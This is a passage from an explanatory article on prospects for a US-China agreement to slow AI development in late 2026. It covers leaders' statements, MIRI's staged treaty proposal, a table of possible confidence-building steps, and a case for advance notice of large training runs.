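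Trump's tone had softened a little by November. Early that month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A verified agreement that bound both countries could in principle meet that condition, whereas a purely American law might not. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A president with that view is unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

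Chinese officials speak more readily about the dangers. At the summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance and promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Promoting open-source AI is hard to reconcile with a halt, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

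Beijing objects strongly to any plan that would keep it behind. When reporters asked about Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* also dismissed the essay. The essay asked Washington to restrict China specifically, so these reactions don't rule out an agreement on equal terms. They do suggest that Chinese leaders would judge any proposal for a pause largely by what happened to the chip controls.

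Neither government has publicly said that it would rather both countries stopped than both carried on, which is the preference a trust dilemma requires. Governments do not always reveal their preferences before a negotiation. American officials, for example, might prefer a mutual halt but still talk about winning to get better terms. But outsiders currently have no good evidence that either government prefers a mutual halt, so a plan that assumes this is based on a guess.

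### Narrower agreements

Some analysts see value in smaller steps even without a slowdown. Although the summit produced no major breakthrough, experts cited by ABC News thought its working groups could stop problems from escalating. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to make relations more stable and less dependent on the two leaders.

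MIRI's proposed path to a treaty also starts with modest promises. The two countries would first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that. The September channel resembles part of the second stage, but this is not evidence that either government has chosen MIRI's plan.

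| Step | Would it reduce computing power? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | No | Both governments agreed to it in September |
| Pledge not to attack critical infrastructure with AI | No | MIRI proposes it as a first step |
| Advance notice of major training runs | No | MIRI proposes it as a second step |
| Joint tests of verification methods | No | MIRI proposes them alongside talks on limits |
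| Cap on training runs | No, but it would restrict how operators use their chips | MIRI's draft treaty contains one |
| Sealing or destroying chips | Yes | The summit texts on AI do not mention it |

Advance notice of training runs may be the most useful step governments have not yet taken. It would burden companies little, because the notice could give only the site, starting date and approximate size. The number of notices would also be manageable, since only about 30 models are likely to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Each government could check the other's notices against satellite images and its own intelligence. If they matched for a year or two, officials would have some evidence that declarations under a stricter agreement might be honest. If they did not match, both sides would learn this before anyone had switched off a data centre.
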